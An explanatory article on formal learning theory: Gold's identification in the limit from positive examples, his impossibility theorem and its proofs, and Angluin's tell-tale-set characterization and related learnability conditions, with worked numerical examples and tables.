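# Learning from positive examples only: Gold's identification in the limit, Valiant's one-sided model and later work

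## Learning a rule from examples with no counterexamples

Learning from positive examples means working out an unknown set from a series of its members, without being told what lies outside it. E. Mark Gold began the mathematical study of the problem with a model he set out in a 1964 RAND Corporation memorandum and then in a 1967 journal article, "Language identification in the limit". Computer scientists have since worked out which collections of candidate sets a learner can tell apart on such evidence, and by what procedures. Linguists and psychologists took an interest because children appear to learn their first language mostly from sentences they hear, with little information about which sentences people don't say.

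A learner who sees only members of a set may never discover that a guess is too large. Suppose someone has a set of positive whole numbers in mind and reads out some members: 2, then 4, then 8. The learner knows that the set is either the powers of two (starting from 2), the even numbers, or all the positive whole numbers. So far all three fit. If the learner guesses the powers of two and the set is really the even numbers, a number such as 6 or 10 will eventually turn up and refute the guess. If the learner guesses the even numbers and the set is really the powers of two, every later number will also be even, so none will ever conflict with the guess. Being told that 6 is not in the set would settle the matter, but the learner gets no counterexamples. Learning theorists call this second mistake overgeneralization, which means guessing a set that properly contains the true one, so that it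 has all the true members and some others.

A cautious learner, which always guesses the smallest set that fits the examples, can still succeed here. It guesses "powers of two" until it sees a number that isn't one, then "even numbers" until it sees an odd number, then "all numbers". It changes its guess at most twice, and it ends up right whichever set is the true one and whatever the order of the examples. This works because the three sets are nested, so there is always a smallest one that fits. The strategy often fails for larger collections of sets.

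### The terms of the model

In Gold's model a *language* is a set of strings, which are finite sequences of symbols from a fixed finite alphabet. The strings need not represent sentences, because the general theory applies to any distinguishable items, including numbers. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that an item could include a description of its own meaning and of the situation in which someone uttered it, so the model covers more than syntax. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, treat the unknown language as the set of correct statements about the world and anything outside it as a hallucination.

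The *class* is the set of candidate languages, and the *target* is the member of the class that produces the examples. The learner knows the class but not the target. The class is usually given as a list L₁, L₂, L₃, …, with a program that decides, for any position i and string w, whether w belongs to Lᵢ. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) stresses that the learner cannot use this program to test whether w belongs to the target, because it does not know the target's position in the list.

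Gold considered two main kinds of evidence. A *text* is an infinite sequence that lists every member of the target and only members, in any order and with any repetitions. A text for the powers of two might begin 8, 2, 2, 32, 4. The number 16 might not appear for another million steps, but it must appear eventually. Because a text is infinite, a text for a finite language must repeat members. An *informant* is an infinite sequence that lists every string over the alphabet, each labeled as in or out of the target, so it contains all the counterexamples that a text lacks.

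A *learner* is a procedure that reads the sequence one item at a time and, after each item, outputs a *hypothesis* based on the items so far. A hypothesis is a finite description of a language, most simply a position on the list. Gold required learners to be computable, but Johnson allows any function from finite sequences to hypotheses.

### Success in the limit

Gold's criterion of success is *identification in the limit*. The definition below follows Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, with slightly simplified notation. In it, t[n] denotes the first n items of a text t, and M(t[n]) is the learner M's guess on those items. M identifies a language L if, for every text t for L, there are a position j with Lⱼ = L and a step n₀ such that M(t[n]) = j for all n > n₀. M identifies a class if it identifies every language in the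 class, and a class is identifiable, or learnable, if some M identifies it.

The same learner must succeed on every text of every language in the class, including texts that an adversary has arranged to confuse it. The step n₀, however, may depend on the language and the text. Before that step the learner may be wrong any number of times, provided that it changes its guess only finitely many times.

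The definition doesn't require the learner to know when its guess is correct. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, describes the model as a game between a teacher and a learner. The teacher announces 6, and the learner guesses the set {6}. After 18 it guesses the multiples of 6, and 60 gives it no reason to change. After 14 it switches to the even numbers, and it keeps that guess after 1002. The teacher never comments on the guesses. If the target is the even numbers, the learner has been right since the fourth example, but it cannot rule out that the target is all numbers and that the first odd one is still to come. Shafer compares the learner to scientists, because observations may refute a scientific hypothesis but never prove it.

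It is also impossible to fix in advance how many examples will be enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show this with a class of just two languages: all strings, and all strings of even length. A learner can identify the class by guessing "even length" until a string of odd length appears, and "all strings" from then on. But suppose somebody promises a correct answer after a thousand distinct examples. An adversary can present a thousand distinct strings of even length. Both languages contain all of them, so whichever language the learner names, the adversary can declare the other to be the target. The learner still converges on every text, but no one can predict when. Lange and colleagues note that, for classes in general, it is undecidable whether the learner has already reached its final hypothesis, meaning that no program can determine this in every case.

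### Why single languages are not the issue

Any single language is trivially learnable under Gold's definition. For example, a learner that ignores its evidence and always answers "English" is right from the first step on every text for English. The definition is therefore a meaningful requirement only when one learner must handle several possible targets.

In Gold's model, whether a class of languages can be learned depends on how the languages relate to one another, not on how complex each one is. Readers have often missed this. Johnson cites a well-known 1996 book on connectionism and development, by Jeffrey Elman and colleagues, in which sentences with relative clauses appear as the sort of structure that may make a language unlearnable according to Gold. Johnson illustrates the point with an infinite class in which no two languages share a string. However complex each language is, the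 first example identifies the target. The powers of 2, the powers of 3, the powers of 5 and so on through the primes form such a class, and a learner who hears 49 can answer "powers of 7" without further examples.

Enlarging a class can make it harder to learn but never easier, because a learner that identifies a class also identifies every part of it. Adding even one candidate can make a previously successful learner fail. For example, a learner that always guesses "even numbers" succeeds when that set is the only candidate, but fails on the powers of two if they are added to the class.

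### An infinite class that a learner can identify

A learner can easily identify the class of all finite languages from text by always guessing exactly the set of items it has seen so far. This works even though the class is infinite and many of its languages overlap or contain one another.

Suppose the target is {2, 4, 8} and the text begins 2, 2, 8, 2, 4. The learner's guesses are {2}, {2}, {2, 8}, {2, 8} and {2, 4, 8}. The rest of the text can only repeat these three numbers, so the guess never changes after that. In general, each member w of the target L first appears at some step m(w). Since L is finite, there is a largest such step, N. From step N onwards, the learner has seen all of L and nothing else, so its guess remains L.

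This learner cannot overgeneralize, because it includes only items it has seen. It also cannot detect when N has passed. A text may repeat 2 and 8 for a very long time before 4 appears, and even then the examples seen so far don't rule out a 10. If the target is infinite, every new item forces a new guess, and the guesses never settle.

### Guessing down a list

Gold called a bolder method identification by enumeration. The learner goes down the list L₁, L₂, L₃, … and guesses the first language consistent with all the evidence so far. With an informant, this method works for any class that can be listed as described above. Suppose the target first appears at position k. Each of the k − 1 languages before it differs from the target on at least one string. The informant eventually presents that string with its label, which permanently eliminates the wrong candidate. The target never conflicts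 with a label, so once all the earlier candidates are eliminated, the learner guesses position k from then on.

The same method can fail on a text, for example when the three sets of numbers are ordered "all numbers", "even numbers", "powers of two" and the target is the powers of two.

| Step | Item from an informant | Guess | Item from a text | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, in | all numbers | 2 | all numbers |
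| 2 | 1, out | even numbers | 4 | all numbers |
| 3 | 4, in | even numbers | 8 | all numbers |
| 4 | 6, out | powers of two | 16 | all numbers |

The informant's label on 1 eliminates the first candidate and its label on 6 eliminates the second, but a learner given the text stays on "all numbers" forever. The proof for informants fails for texts when an earlier language in the list properly contains the target, because no item in the text conflicts with that language. An earlier language that lacks some member of the target is still eliminated when that member appears. On a text, enumeration therefore always settles on the first language in the list that *contains* the target, whether or not it is the target.

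In some classes the learner cannot overgeneralize, because no set properly contains another. Shafer gives the example of the sets that each leave out exactly one number (everything except 1, everything except 2, and so on). The learner guesses that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen, and it is right once every number below the missing one has appeared. In other classes the learner can avoid overgeneralizing by trying smaller languages before larger ones, as the cautious learner of 2, 4 and 8 does. But some classes cannot be listed in such an order. One example consists of {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all numbers. The set of all numbers would have to come after infinitely many others, but every position on a list has only finitely many before it. This rules out only the method of trying languages in order, but Gold proved that every learner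 fails on classes of this kind.

Far more can be learned from an informant than from a text. According to Gold's abstract, reprinted under 1967 in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the context-sensitive languages, a broad family defined by certain rewriting grammars, are learnable from an informant. From a text, even the regular languages, the simple ones that a machine with finitely many states can recognize, are not learnable as a class. By Johnson's account, Gold also showed that the class of all languages with a computable membership test is not learnable even from an informant. This is because enumeration needs a computable list of tests, and any program that lists a working test for each of these languages must also list programs that sometimes run forever.

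### What Gold wanted, and what Valiant asked

Gold's purpose was partly practical. Lange and colleagues quote him as wanting "a precise model for the intuitive notion 'able to speak a language'" so that he could investigate how to achieve the ability artificially. People cannot write down the full rules of the language they speak, so a machine would have to learn it from examples. Gold was also motivated in part by how children learn language, which is the natural reason to study texts. As Shafer observes, a child will hear "don't tickle me", but will rarely hear "don't giggle me" together with a sign that the phrase is wrong. Johnson reports that Gold thought the languages in his model "too simple to do anything with".

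Gold's model conflicts with ordinary reasoning about examples that never appear. Shafer imagines Alice, who eats with Bob every day in a cafeteria that serves pasta, soup and salad. Bob has never ordered the salad, and Alice sensibly concludes that he won't. In Gold's model, two million lunches of pasta and soup give her no more evidence for this than one lunch of each, because a text may repeat its items at any rate and any item may first appear arbitrarily late. If the examples are random draws, a long absence does become evidence.

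A hypothesis can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is an item that it wrongly includes, and a *false negative* is one that it wrongly leaves out. If the target is the powers of two and the guess is the even numbers, then 6, 10 and 12 are among the false positives. If the target is the even numbers and the guess is the powers of two, the same numbers are false negatives. A positive example can reveal a false negative, because it may be an item the hypothesis leaves out, but it can never reveal a false positive. A text will therefore refute any guess that has at least one false negative, but it cannot refute a guess whose errors are all false positives. Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) takes up a related problem, with random examples, limited computing time and answers that need only be approximately right. Its learning procedures may produce a small share of false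 negatives but no false positives.

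## Gold's impossibility theorem and its proof

In its best-known form, Gold's theorem is that no class containing every finite language and at least one infinite language is identifiable in the limit from text. The class of all finite languages is learnable on its own, but adding any one infinite language makes it unlearnable.

The proof does not use most of the finite languages. If a class contains languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …, each properly contained in the next, and also contains their union L∞, then no learner can identify the class from text, whatever else it contains. Johnson proves this more general form of the theorem, in which the languages in the chain may be infinite. Alves (2021) points out in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* that the best-known form follows from it. If s₁, s₂, s₃, … are the members of an infinite language, then the finite sets {s₁}, {s₁, s₂},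 {s₁, s₂, s₃}, … form a chain whose union is that language.

A standard example is the class containing {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, together with the set of all natural numbers, including 0. It lacks most finite sets, such as {3, 7}, but no learner can identify it because it contains a chain and its union.

### The adversary's strategy

The proof uses an imaginary adversary who chooses examples based on the learner's guesses. The adversary tries to produce a text, for some language in the class, on which the learner fails.

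1. The adversary lists members of L₁, in such a way that going on forever would produce a text for L₁. A learner that can identify L₁ must at some point guess L₁. When it does, the adversary moves on.
2. The adversary now lists members of L₂. Everything shown so far also belongs to L₂, so the sequence is still a proper beginning of a text for L₂. The learner must at some point guess L₂, and the adversary moves on again.
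3. The adversary continues in the same way with L₃, L₄ and so on. To make sure of leaving nothing out, it fixes an order for the members of L∞ at the start. At stage n it shows every one of the first n members that belongs to Lₙ before it moves on.

If the learner never guesses Lₙ at stage n, the adversary stays at that stage forever, producing a text for Lₙ from which the learner fails to identify Lₙ. If the learner guesses correctly at every stage, the adversary passes through all of them. The resulting sequence contains every member of L∞ and nothing else, so it is a text for L∞. On this text the learner guesses L₁, then L₂, then L₃, and so on forever. None of these is L∞, so the learner never settles on the right answer.

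For the sets {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, the adversary repeats 0 until the learner guesses {0}, then repeats 1 until the learner guesses {0, 1}, and continues in the same way with 2 and each later number. The table shows this strategy against three learners.

| Learner's rule | Text | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the smallest set in the class that fits | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | all natural numbers | The guess changes at every step |
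| Do the same, but guess "all natural numbers" once three different numbers have appeared | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, … | {0, 1, 2} | The learner guesses "all natural numbers" forever |
| Guess "all natural numbers", but switch to the smallest set that fits whenever the last 1,000 items contain nothing new | 0 repeated 1,001 times, then 1 repeated 1,001 times, and so on | all natural numbers | The learner switches to a finite set again and again |

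The third learner treats a long absence as evidence, as Alice does in the cafeteria. Raising the threshold from 1,000 to a million, or raising it after every mistake, doesn't help because the adversary can always wait longer. A learner that never switches will fail on the finite sets instead. Johnson discusses a similar rule with a threshold of 1,000 sentences, and notes that the proof covers learners with any such bias, strategy or memory limit.

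A learner is a fixed function from sequences to guesses, so the text that defeats it exists even if no real adversary predicts those guesses and constructs it.

### A second proof

Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum gave a different proof of the theorem in 1975, which Shafer follows in his lecture notes. It relies on *locking sequences*. A locking sequence for a language L is a finite sequence of members of L after which the learner guesses L and keeps that guess, whatever further members of L it sees.

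Any learner that identifies L has a locking sequence for L. If it had none, then after any finite sequence of members of L, some further members would change its guess. The adversary could take an ordinary text for L and insert such members after each item. The result would still be a text for L, but the learner would change its guess infinitely often.

Suppose a class contains all the finite languages and one infinite language, say the even numbers. Suppose also that a learner identifies the even numbers and has the locking sequence 4, 2, 8. The adversary shows 4, 2, 8, 8, 8, …, repeating 8 forever, which is a text for {2, 4, 8}. The learner keeps guessing "even numbers" because every example after the locking sequence is even, so it fails on {2, 4, 8}, which is also in the class. The same argument works against any learner that identifies the infinite language, because it must lock onto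 that language after finitely many examples, and a finite language in the class always contains all of those examples.

### Failure without an increasing chain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, discuss the class made up of the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer. This class has no infinite chain, because none of the sets lacking an integer contains another, and the only nesting is between one of them and the full set.

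The adversary fixes an order for the integers, such as 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, …, and picks one to hold back. It lists the others in order until the learner guesses that exactly this integer is missing. The adversary then shows the earliest integer in the order that has not yet appeared and picks another unseen integer to hold back. It can always do this because it has shown only finitely many integers, and the examples so far fit the new choice equally well. The adversary repeats these steps each time the learner guesses the held-back integer. If the learner ever fails to guess it, the adversary holds that integer back forever, and the learner fails to identify the set of all the others. Otherwise every integer eventually appears, so the sequence is a text for all the integers, but the learner guesses infinitely often that one is missing and never settles on the full set.

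For example, one learner succeeds on the deletions alone by always guessing that the earliest unseen integer is missing. The adversary holds back 0 and shows −1, so the learner guesses "everything except 0". The adversary then shows 0, and the guess becomes "everything except 1". When the adversary shows 1, the guess becomes "everything except −2". The text continues as −1, 0, 1, −2, 2, …, and the learner is wrong at every step.

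The deletions and the set of all integers are each learnable, but together they are not. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) also points out that the union of two identifiable classes can be unidentifiable. In both this example and the increasing chains, the class has a language whose every finite subset also fits inside a smaller language of the class. Dana Angluin later built the exact condition for learnability on this observation.

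### Consequences for the standard families of languages

The theorem implies that the class of regular languages cannot be identified in the limit from positive examples, because it includes every finite language and at least one infinite one. Regular languages are those that finite-state machines can recognize. Every finite language is regular because a machine's states can encode a complete list of the language's strings. Some infinite languages are regular too, such as the set of all strings made up only of the letter a.

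Every class that includes the regular languages therefore fails from text too. Gold compared types of evidence on a scale of such classes, each containing the one before. After the regular languages come the context-free languages, whose rules replace a symbol regardless of its neighbors, and the context-sensitive languages, whose rules may depend on them. Next are the *primitive recursive* languages, whose membership tests always finish because they fix the number of repetitions of every loop before it begins. The recursive languages are those with any computable membership test, and the recursively enumerable languages are those whose members some program can list. From an informant, guessing down a list works for all the primitive recursive languages, including the context-sensitive ones.

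Some summaries overstate the theorem. Pinker (1979), in *Formal models of language learning*, writes that only the finite languages are learnable from text, which is true only of the classes on Gold's scale. Charikar and colleagues describe Gold as ruling out essentially every interesting collection that contains an infinite language. But the one-point deletions are all infinite, and a simple learner identifies them.

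### Gold's table of presentations

Gold also varied how the learner receives its evidence and what kind of description it must give. He considered texts in any order, texts that a computable rule generates, and texts that a primitive recursive rule generates. He considered three kinds of informant, including one that lets the learner choose which strings to ask about. All three informants are equally powerful, because an informant eventually labels every string and the learner can wait. The learner's guess could be either a membership test, which Gold called a *tester*, or a program that lists the members, which he called a *generator*.

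The table gives the largest class on Gold's scale that a learner can identify in each case, according to Johnson.

| Evidence | Form of guess | Largest learnable class |
|---|---|---|
| Text in any order | tester or generator | finite languages |
| Text from a computable rule | tester or generator | finite languages |
| Text from a primitive recursive rule | tester | finite languages |
| Text from a primitive recursive rule | generator | recursively enumerable languages |
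| Any informant | tester or generator | primitive recursive languages |

Surprisingly, if a primitive recursive rule produces the text and the learner may answer with a generator, the learner can identify every class on the scale, including some that it could not identify even from an informant. Pinker explains that the rule takes a time t and produces the item that the learner sees at that time. A program can list all primitive recursive rules, so the learner can try them in order, as it would try languages in order with an informant. Every wrong rule eventually produces an item that doesn't match the text, so the learner settles on a right one and can list the whole language by running it.

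Suppose the text begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5. In the ordinary model the second 5 adds no information, but here it rules out "at time t, show t" (counting from time 0), which would have produced a 6. The rule "show t up to 5, and 5 from then on" still fits, so the learner may now guess {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. If a 6 turns up later, that rule fails too. The learner can thus use the order of the items to reject a guess that was too large, which it could never do from the items alone.

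The learner fails if it has to answer with a tester, even when it has found the right rule. To choose between a finite set and the set of all natural numbers, it must determine whether the rule ever stops producing new numbers. No program can do this for every rule, even if it is allowed to change its answer finitely many times.

The adversary can still produce a text that defeats the learner who searches for rules, but no primitive recursive rule can generate that text. Allowing all computable rules brings back the failure because a program cannot list exactly the rules that always produce an item. Pinker finds it hard to believe that the time since learning began determines every sentence a child hears. He also describes a less rigid order, which Jerome Feldman studied in 1972. Here the learner can calculate a time by which every sentence up to a given length will have appeared. Any string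 within that length that is still missing by then is not in the language, so the learner has in effect received a negative example.

### What the theorem assumes

Gold's theorem concerns the worst case. A learner fails if it fails on even one text, and this text may be different for each learner. For example, the learner with the threshold of 1,000 items identifies every set {0, …, n} on every text. It also identifies the set of all natural numbers on any text in which new numbers keep appearing at intervals of less than 1,000 items. It still fails by Gold's standard, because some texts for the natural numbers have longer gaps.

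The theorem also depends on requiring a single learner for the whole class. One learner can identify all the finite sets, and another can always answer "all natural numbers". Together they cover every target, but no single learner can always determine which of the two to follow.

The learner must also identify the target exactly. Alves instead requires only that the distance between the guess and the target shrink to zero, under some measure of distance between languages. If any two different languages are at distance 1, this is the same as exact identification, and Gold's theorem follows. But the result changes if the distance from a finite language to the infinite language L∞ is 1 divided by the number of strings they share. The distance from {0, …, n} to the set of all natural numbers is then 1/(n + 1), so a learner that repeats back what it has seen gets arbitrarily close to the full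 set. Under this measure, the class of all finite languages plus L∞ becomes learnable. Alves does not consider this a realistic way around the theorem, because the measure only counts strings and ignores the structure of the language.

When texts may come in any order, the theorem doesn't depend on Gold's requirement that learners be computable, because the adversary argument works against any function from sequences to guesses. *Variants of Partial Learning in Inductive Inference* notes that even a learner with an oracle cannot identify all finite sets plus one infinite set from text. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer.

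Computability does matter if the texts must come from computable rules. A learner without computational limits could go through all such rules and find the right one, just as a computable learner does with the primitive recursive rules. It could also identify all the recursive languages from an informant, which no computable learner can do. On texts in arbitrary order, more computing power makes no difference, because the examples lack the information the learner needs.

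## Tell-tale sets: the condition for learnability in the limit

Every learner fails on the class containing the integers and their one-point deletions, because any finite sample of integers also fits one of the deletions. In "Inductive inference of formal languages from positive data" (1980), Dana Angluin proved that, apart from a question of computability, a class is unlearnable only if it contains a language whose every finite sample also fits a smaller language in the class, one contained in the first.

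A *tell-tale set* for a language L is a finite subset T of L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once all of T has appeared in the text, the learner can guess L without overgeneralizing, because any language in the class that is a proper subset of L lacks some member of T and so cannot be the target.

In the class made up of the powers of two, the even numbers and all the positive whole numbers, {6} is a tell-tale set for the even numbers, because the powers of two, the only smaller set in the class, do not include 6. The set {2, 4, 8} is not a tell-tale set for the even numbers, because the powers of two contain it. Whether a set is a tell-tale depends on the class. If the multiples of 6 are added to this class, {6} no longer works for the even numbers, but {2, 6} does. T must be finite because a learner never sees all of an infinite language.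 Without that requirement, L would always be its own tell-tale set.

### Angluin's theorem

The theorem concerns classes given, as before, by a list L₁, L₂, L₃, … and a program that tests membership. A computable learner can identify such a class from text if and only if some program, given i, lists the members of a tell-tale set for Lᵢ. The program must list only finitely many items for each i, but it need not stop or signal that the set is complete.

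If the learner need not be computable, it is enough that every language in the class has a tell-tale set. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) proves this for countable classes, whose languages can be put in a list. No learner can identify an uncountable class, because a learner makes one guess for each finite sequence of examples and there are only countably many such sequences.

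In the class of sets of multiples Mₖ = {k, 2k, 3k, …}, each Mₖ has the tell-tale set {k}. If k belongs to Mⱼ, then k is a multiple of j, so Mⱼ contains every multiple of k and cannot be a proper subset of Mₖ. The set of all integers has no tell-tale set in a class that also contains every set formed by removing one integer from it. Any finite set T leaves out some integer n, so the set of all integers except n is a proper subset that contains T.

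The 2025 paper also restates the condition in terms of topology, the mathematics of nearness and limits. Each language is a point, and each finite set of strings defines a neighborhood of all the languages that contain that set. A tell-tale set for L defines a neighborhood of L that contains none of L's proper subsets. The set of all integers has no such neighborhood because each of its neighborhoods contains some of the deletions.

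Adding or removing a single string can change whether a class of languages is learnable. Suppose a class contains the set of all integers and every one-point deletion (the integers with one removed), and the letter x is added to each deletion but not to the full set. The deletions are then no longer subsets of the full set, and the class is learnable. The learner guesses "all integers" until x appears, then treats the target as one of the deletions. Removing x from every language makes the class unlearnable again. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* calls Gold's model "brittle" because of cases like this.

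### A learner that waits for the tell-tale

Angluin's learner goes down the list, as in Gold's identification by enumeration, but it also checks for tell-tales. After n examples it does the following:

1. It runs the tell-tale program for n steps on each of the first n languages and notes which items the program has listed so far.
2. It guesses the first of these languages that contains all the examples and whose listed tell-tale items have all appeared among the examples.
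3. If no language passes both tests, it makes some fixed default guess.

The table shows how this learner runs on the list M₁, M₂, M₃, … when the target is M₂, the even numbers. In this example, the program lists the tell-tale k for Mₖ immediately.

| Step | New example | First language to pass | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | none | 1, the tell-tale for M₁, has not appeared |
| 2 | 12 | none | 2, the tell-tale for M₂, has not appeared |
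| 3 | 8 | none | M₃ does not contain 4 |
| 4 | 16 | M₄ | M₄ contains all four examples, and 4 has appeared |
| 5 | 6 | none | M₄ does not contain 6 |
| 6 | 2 | M₂ | M₂ contains all the examples, and 2 has appeared |

The guess stays at M₂ from step 6 onwards. Plain enumeration would have guessed M₁, the set of all positive whole numbers, at every step.

To see why the method always works, let k be the first position of the target in the list. The target contains every example. Its tell-tale set is a finite subset of the target, so eventually the program has listed the whole set and all its elements have appeared in the text. From then on, Lₖ passes both tests, and the learner can go wrong only by choosing one of the k − 1 earlier languages, all of which differ from the target.

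Some earlier languages may lack a member of the target. When that member appears, the language fails the first test and can never pass it again. This eliminates every earlier language that is a proper subset of the target or only partly overlaps with it.

Any other earlier language Lᵢ properly contains the target, so no example will ever contradict it, and plain enumeration never moves past it. But the target, as a proper subset of Lᵢ, cannot contain the whole tell-tale set of Lᵢ, so at least one item of that set will never appear in the text. Once the program has listed that item, Lᵢ fails the second test permanently. Until then the learner may overgeneralize by guessing Lᵢ. After finitely many steps all the earlier languages have failed, and the learner guesses k forever.

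This argument uses the tell-tale set of Lᵢ only when the target comes later in the list. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026), which extends Angluin's algorithm to examples that carry extra information, notes that a tell-tale set need only rule out proper subsets of its language that come later. A learner that tries smaller languages before larger ones therefore does not need tell-tales.

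### Why every learnable class has tell-tales

The converse relies on Blum and Blum's result that every learner identifying L has a locking sequence for L, after which no further members of L change the learner's guess.

The items in a locking sequence for L form a tell-tale set T, which is a finite subset of L. No language L′ in the class can contain T and be a proper subset of L. If one did, the locking sequence could be the beginning of a text for L′. Every later item in this text would belong to L′ and therefore to L, so the learner would keep guessing L and never identify L′.

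For example, the cautious learner that guesses "powers of two", then "even numbers", then "all numbers" locks onto the even numbers after seeing 6, and {6} is a tell-tale set for the even numbers. It does not lock on after the sequence 2, 4, 8, because a later 6 changes its guess from "powers of two" to "even numbers".

Angluin's theorem also requires a program that lists the tell-tales. If the learner is computable, a program can find them by searching for a locking sequence, much as in Lange and colleagues' proof. The program starts with one member of L as its candidate sequence. It then tries continuations made of members of L, running the learner on each. When a continuation changes the learner's guess, the program adds it to the candidate, together with the next member of L in a fixed order, and resumes the search. It lists every item that enters the candidate.

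The candidate can grow only finitely many times, because otherwise it would become a text for L on which the learner never converges. The final candidate is a locking sequence, so the listed items form a tell-tale set. But the program cannot determine whether a candidate is final, since an untested continuation might still change the guess. The theorem therefore requires only that the program list the tell-tale, not that it stop when the list is complete.

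### Tell-tales that no program can list

Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* that the existence of tell-tale sets does not guarantee an algorithm for identification, a result they credit to Angluin's 1980 paper. One can see why by constructing a class that has tell-tale sets but no program that can list them.

All programs can be numbered P₀, P₁, P₂, …. For each program Pₑ, the class contains an infinite language Bₑ with the items (e, 0), (e, 1), (e, 2), …. We run Pₑ and treat its output as a proposed tell-tale set for Bₑ, ignoring any items outside Bₑ because a tell-tale set for Bₑ cannot contain them. For each step s, the class also contains a finite decoy with the items (e, 0), …, (e, m), where (e, m) is the highest item that Pₑ has listed by step s (or m = 0 if it has listed none). If Pₑ later lists a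 higher item, the decoy also contains a flag, which is an item outside Bₑ that records the step at which this happens. A program can decide whether a decoy contains the flag for step r by running Pₑ for r steps.

Suppose Pₑ lists only finitely many items of Bₑ, and let (e, m) be the highest of them. Then the decoy {(e, 0), …, (e, m)} never receives a flag. It contains every item of Bₑ that Pₑ listed and is a proper subset of Bₑ, so Pₑ has not listed a tell-tale set. If Pₑ lists infinitely many items, it fails because tell-tale sets are finite. Every program therefore fails on at least one language.

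Yet every language in the class has a tell-tale set. Each decoy is finite, so it is its own tell-tale. For Bₑ, the single item (e, m + 1) is enough in the first case, because no decoy that lies inside Bₑ contains it. In the second case every decoy has a flag, so none lies inside Bₑ and any finite subset of Bₑ is a tell-tale.

A learner could identify this class if it had reliable answers to questions of the form "is Lᵢ a subset of Lⱼ?", which Kalavasis and colleagues call subset queries. After n examples, it would take those of the first n languages that contain all the examples and guess the first one that does not properly contain another. Once the target's tell-tale set has appeared, no language properly contained in the target contains all the examples, so the learner does not rule out the target. It does rule out any earlier language that properly contains the target, because the target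 also contains all the examples. This learner succeeds on every class whose languages have tell-tale sets, without being given those sets.

Requiring a program that lists each tell-tale set and then stops would be too strict, because Lange and colleagues describe a learnable class for which no such program exists. For each k, the class contains the infinite language Aₖ = {(k, 0), (k, 1), (k, 2), …}. If the k-th program halts on input k after s steps, the class also contains the finite sets {(k, 0), …, (k, m)} for every m from 1 to s. A program can still list a tell-tale set for Aₖ by listing (k, 0), running the k-th program on input k, and adding (k, s + 1) if that run halts after s steps.

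But a program that listed a tell-tale set for each Aₖ and then stopped could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever halts, and no program can do that. Suppose the highest item in the list for Aₖ is (k, m). If the k-th program halts after s steps, then m must be greater than s, because otherwise one of the finite sets would contain the whole list. Running the k-th program for m steps would therefore show whether it ever halts.

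For this class, Angluin's learner may guess Aₖ while the k-th program is still running, then withdraw the guess when the program halts, even though no example has contradicted the guess. A *conservative* learner changes its guess only when an example contradicts it, so it can never recover from overgeneralizing. Lange and Zeugmann proved that no conservative learner can identify this class. They also showed that a class is conservatively learnable exactly when a program can produce complete tell-tale sets for some list of languages that includes the class.

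### Conditions that are easier to check

Kalavasis and colleagues know of no way to test, without a strong oracle, whether a class is identifiable. Researchers often prove that a class is learnable by checking a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary.

Angluin's own condition was *finite thickness*, which means that every string belongs to only finitely many languages in the class. The sets of multiples have finite thickness. For example, 12 belongs only to M₁, M₂, M₃, M₄, M₆ and M₁₂. In such a class, a tell-tale set for L can start with any member w of L. Only finitely many proper subsets of L in the class contain w, and adding a member of L missing from each subset completes the tell-tale set. The class with the halting programs also has finite thickness, so this condition doesn't guarantee a conservative learner.

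Wright introduced a weaker condition, *finite elasticity*, in 1989, and Motoki, Shinohara and Wright later corrected its definition. A class has infinite elasticity if there are strings w₀, w₁, w₂, … and languages K₁, K₂, K₃, … in the class such that each Kₙ contains w₀, …, wₙ₋₁ but not wₙ. A learner could then guess a language that fits all the examples so far, have the next example refute it, and repeat this forever. A class has finite elasticity if no such sequences exist.

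Finite thickness implies finite elasticity. In the definition of infinite elasticity, every Kₙ contains w₀. With finite thickness, only finitely many different languages contain w₀, so some language must occur twice, as Kₙ and later as Kₘ. This is impossible, because Kₘ contains wₙ and Kₙ does not.

A *characteristic set* for L is a finite subset S of L such that every language in the class that contains S also contains all of L. This is stronger than being a tell-tale set, because S must also rule out languages that only partly overlap with L. Once S has appeared, L is the smallest language in the class that fits the examples. *Positive Characteristic Sets for Relational Pattern Languages* (2025) uses "positive characteristic sets" for a different notion, which a class has exactly when it has tell-tales.

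If a class has finite elasticity, every language L in it has a characteristic set. To build one, we start with one member of L. Whenever some language in the class contains all the items chosen so far but lacks a member of L, we add that member. Finite elasticity guarantees that this process ends, and then every language in the class that contains the chosen items contains all of L. A program can carry out the search and list the items as it finds them. This gives Wright's theorem, stated in Mukouchi's *Inductive Inference of an Approximate Concept from Positive Data* (1993), that a program can list the tell-tale sets of any class with finite elasticity.

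Kobayashi proved that a class is learnable whenever its languages have characteristic sets, even if those sets are unknown. After n examples, a learner can take the languages among the first n that contain all the examples and compare them on the first n strings in some fixed order. It guesses the first language that, on these strings, is a subset of all the others. Once a characteristic set for the target has appeared in the examples, the target always passes this test. Any earlier language that properly contains the target eventually fails, because the comparison reaches a string that is in that language but not in the target.

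Each of these conditions therefore implies the next, but none of the implications can be reversed, as the following classes show.

| Class | Finite thickness | Finite elasticity | Characteristic sets | Tell-tale sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of multiples | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| All sets of exactly two numbers | no | yes | yes | yes |
| {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, … | no | no | yes | yes |
| One-point deletions of the integers | no | no | no | yes |
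| The same deletions and the set of all integers | no | no | no | no |

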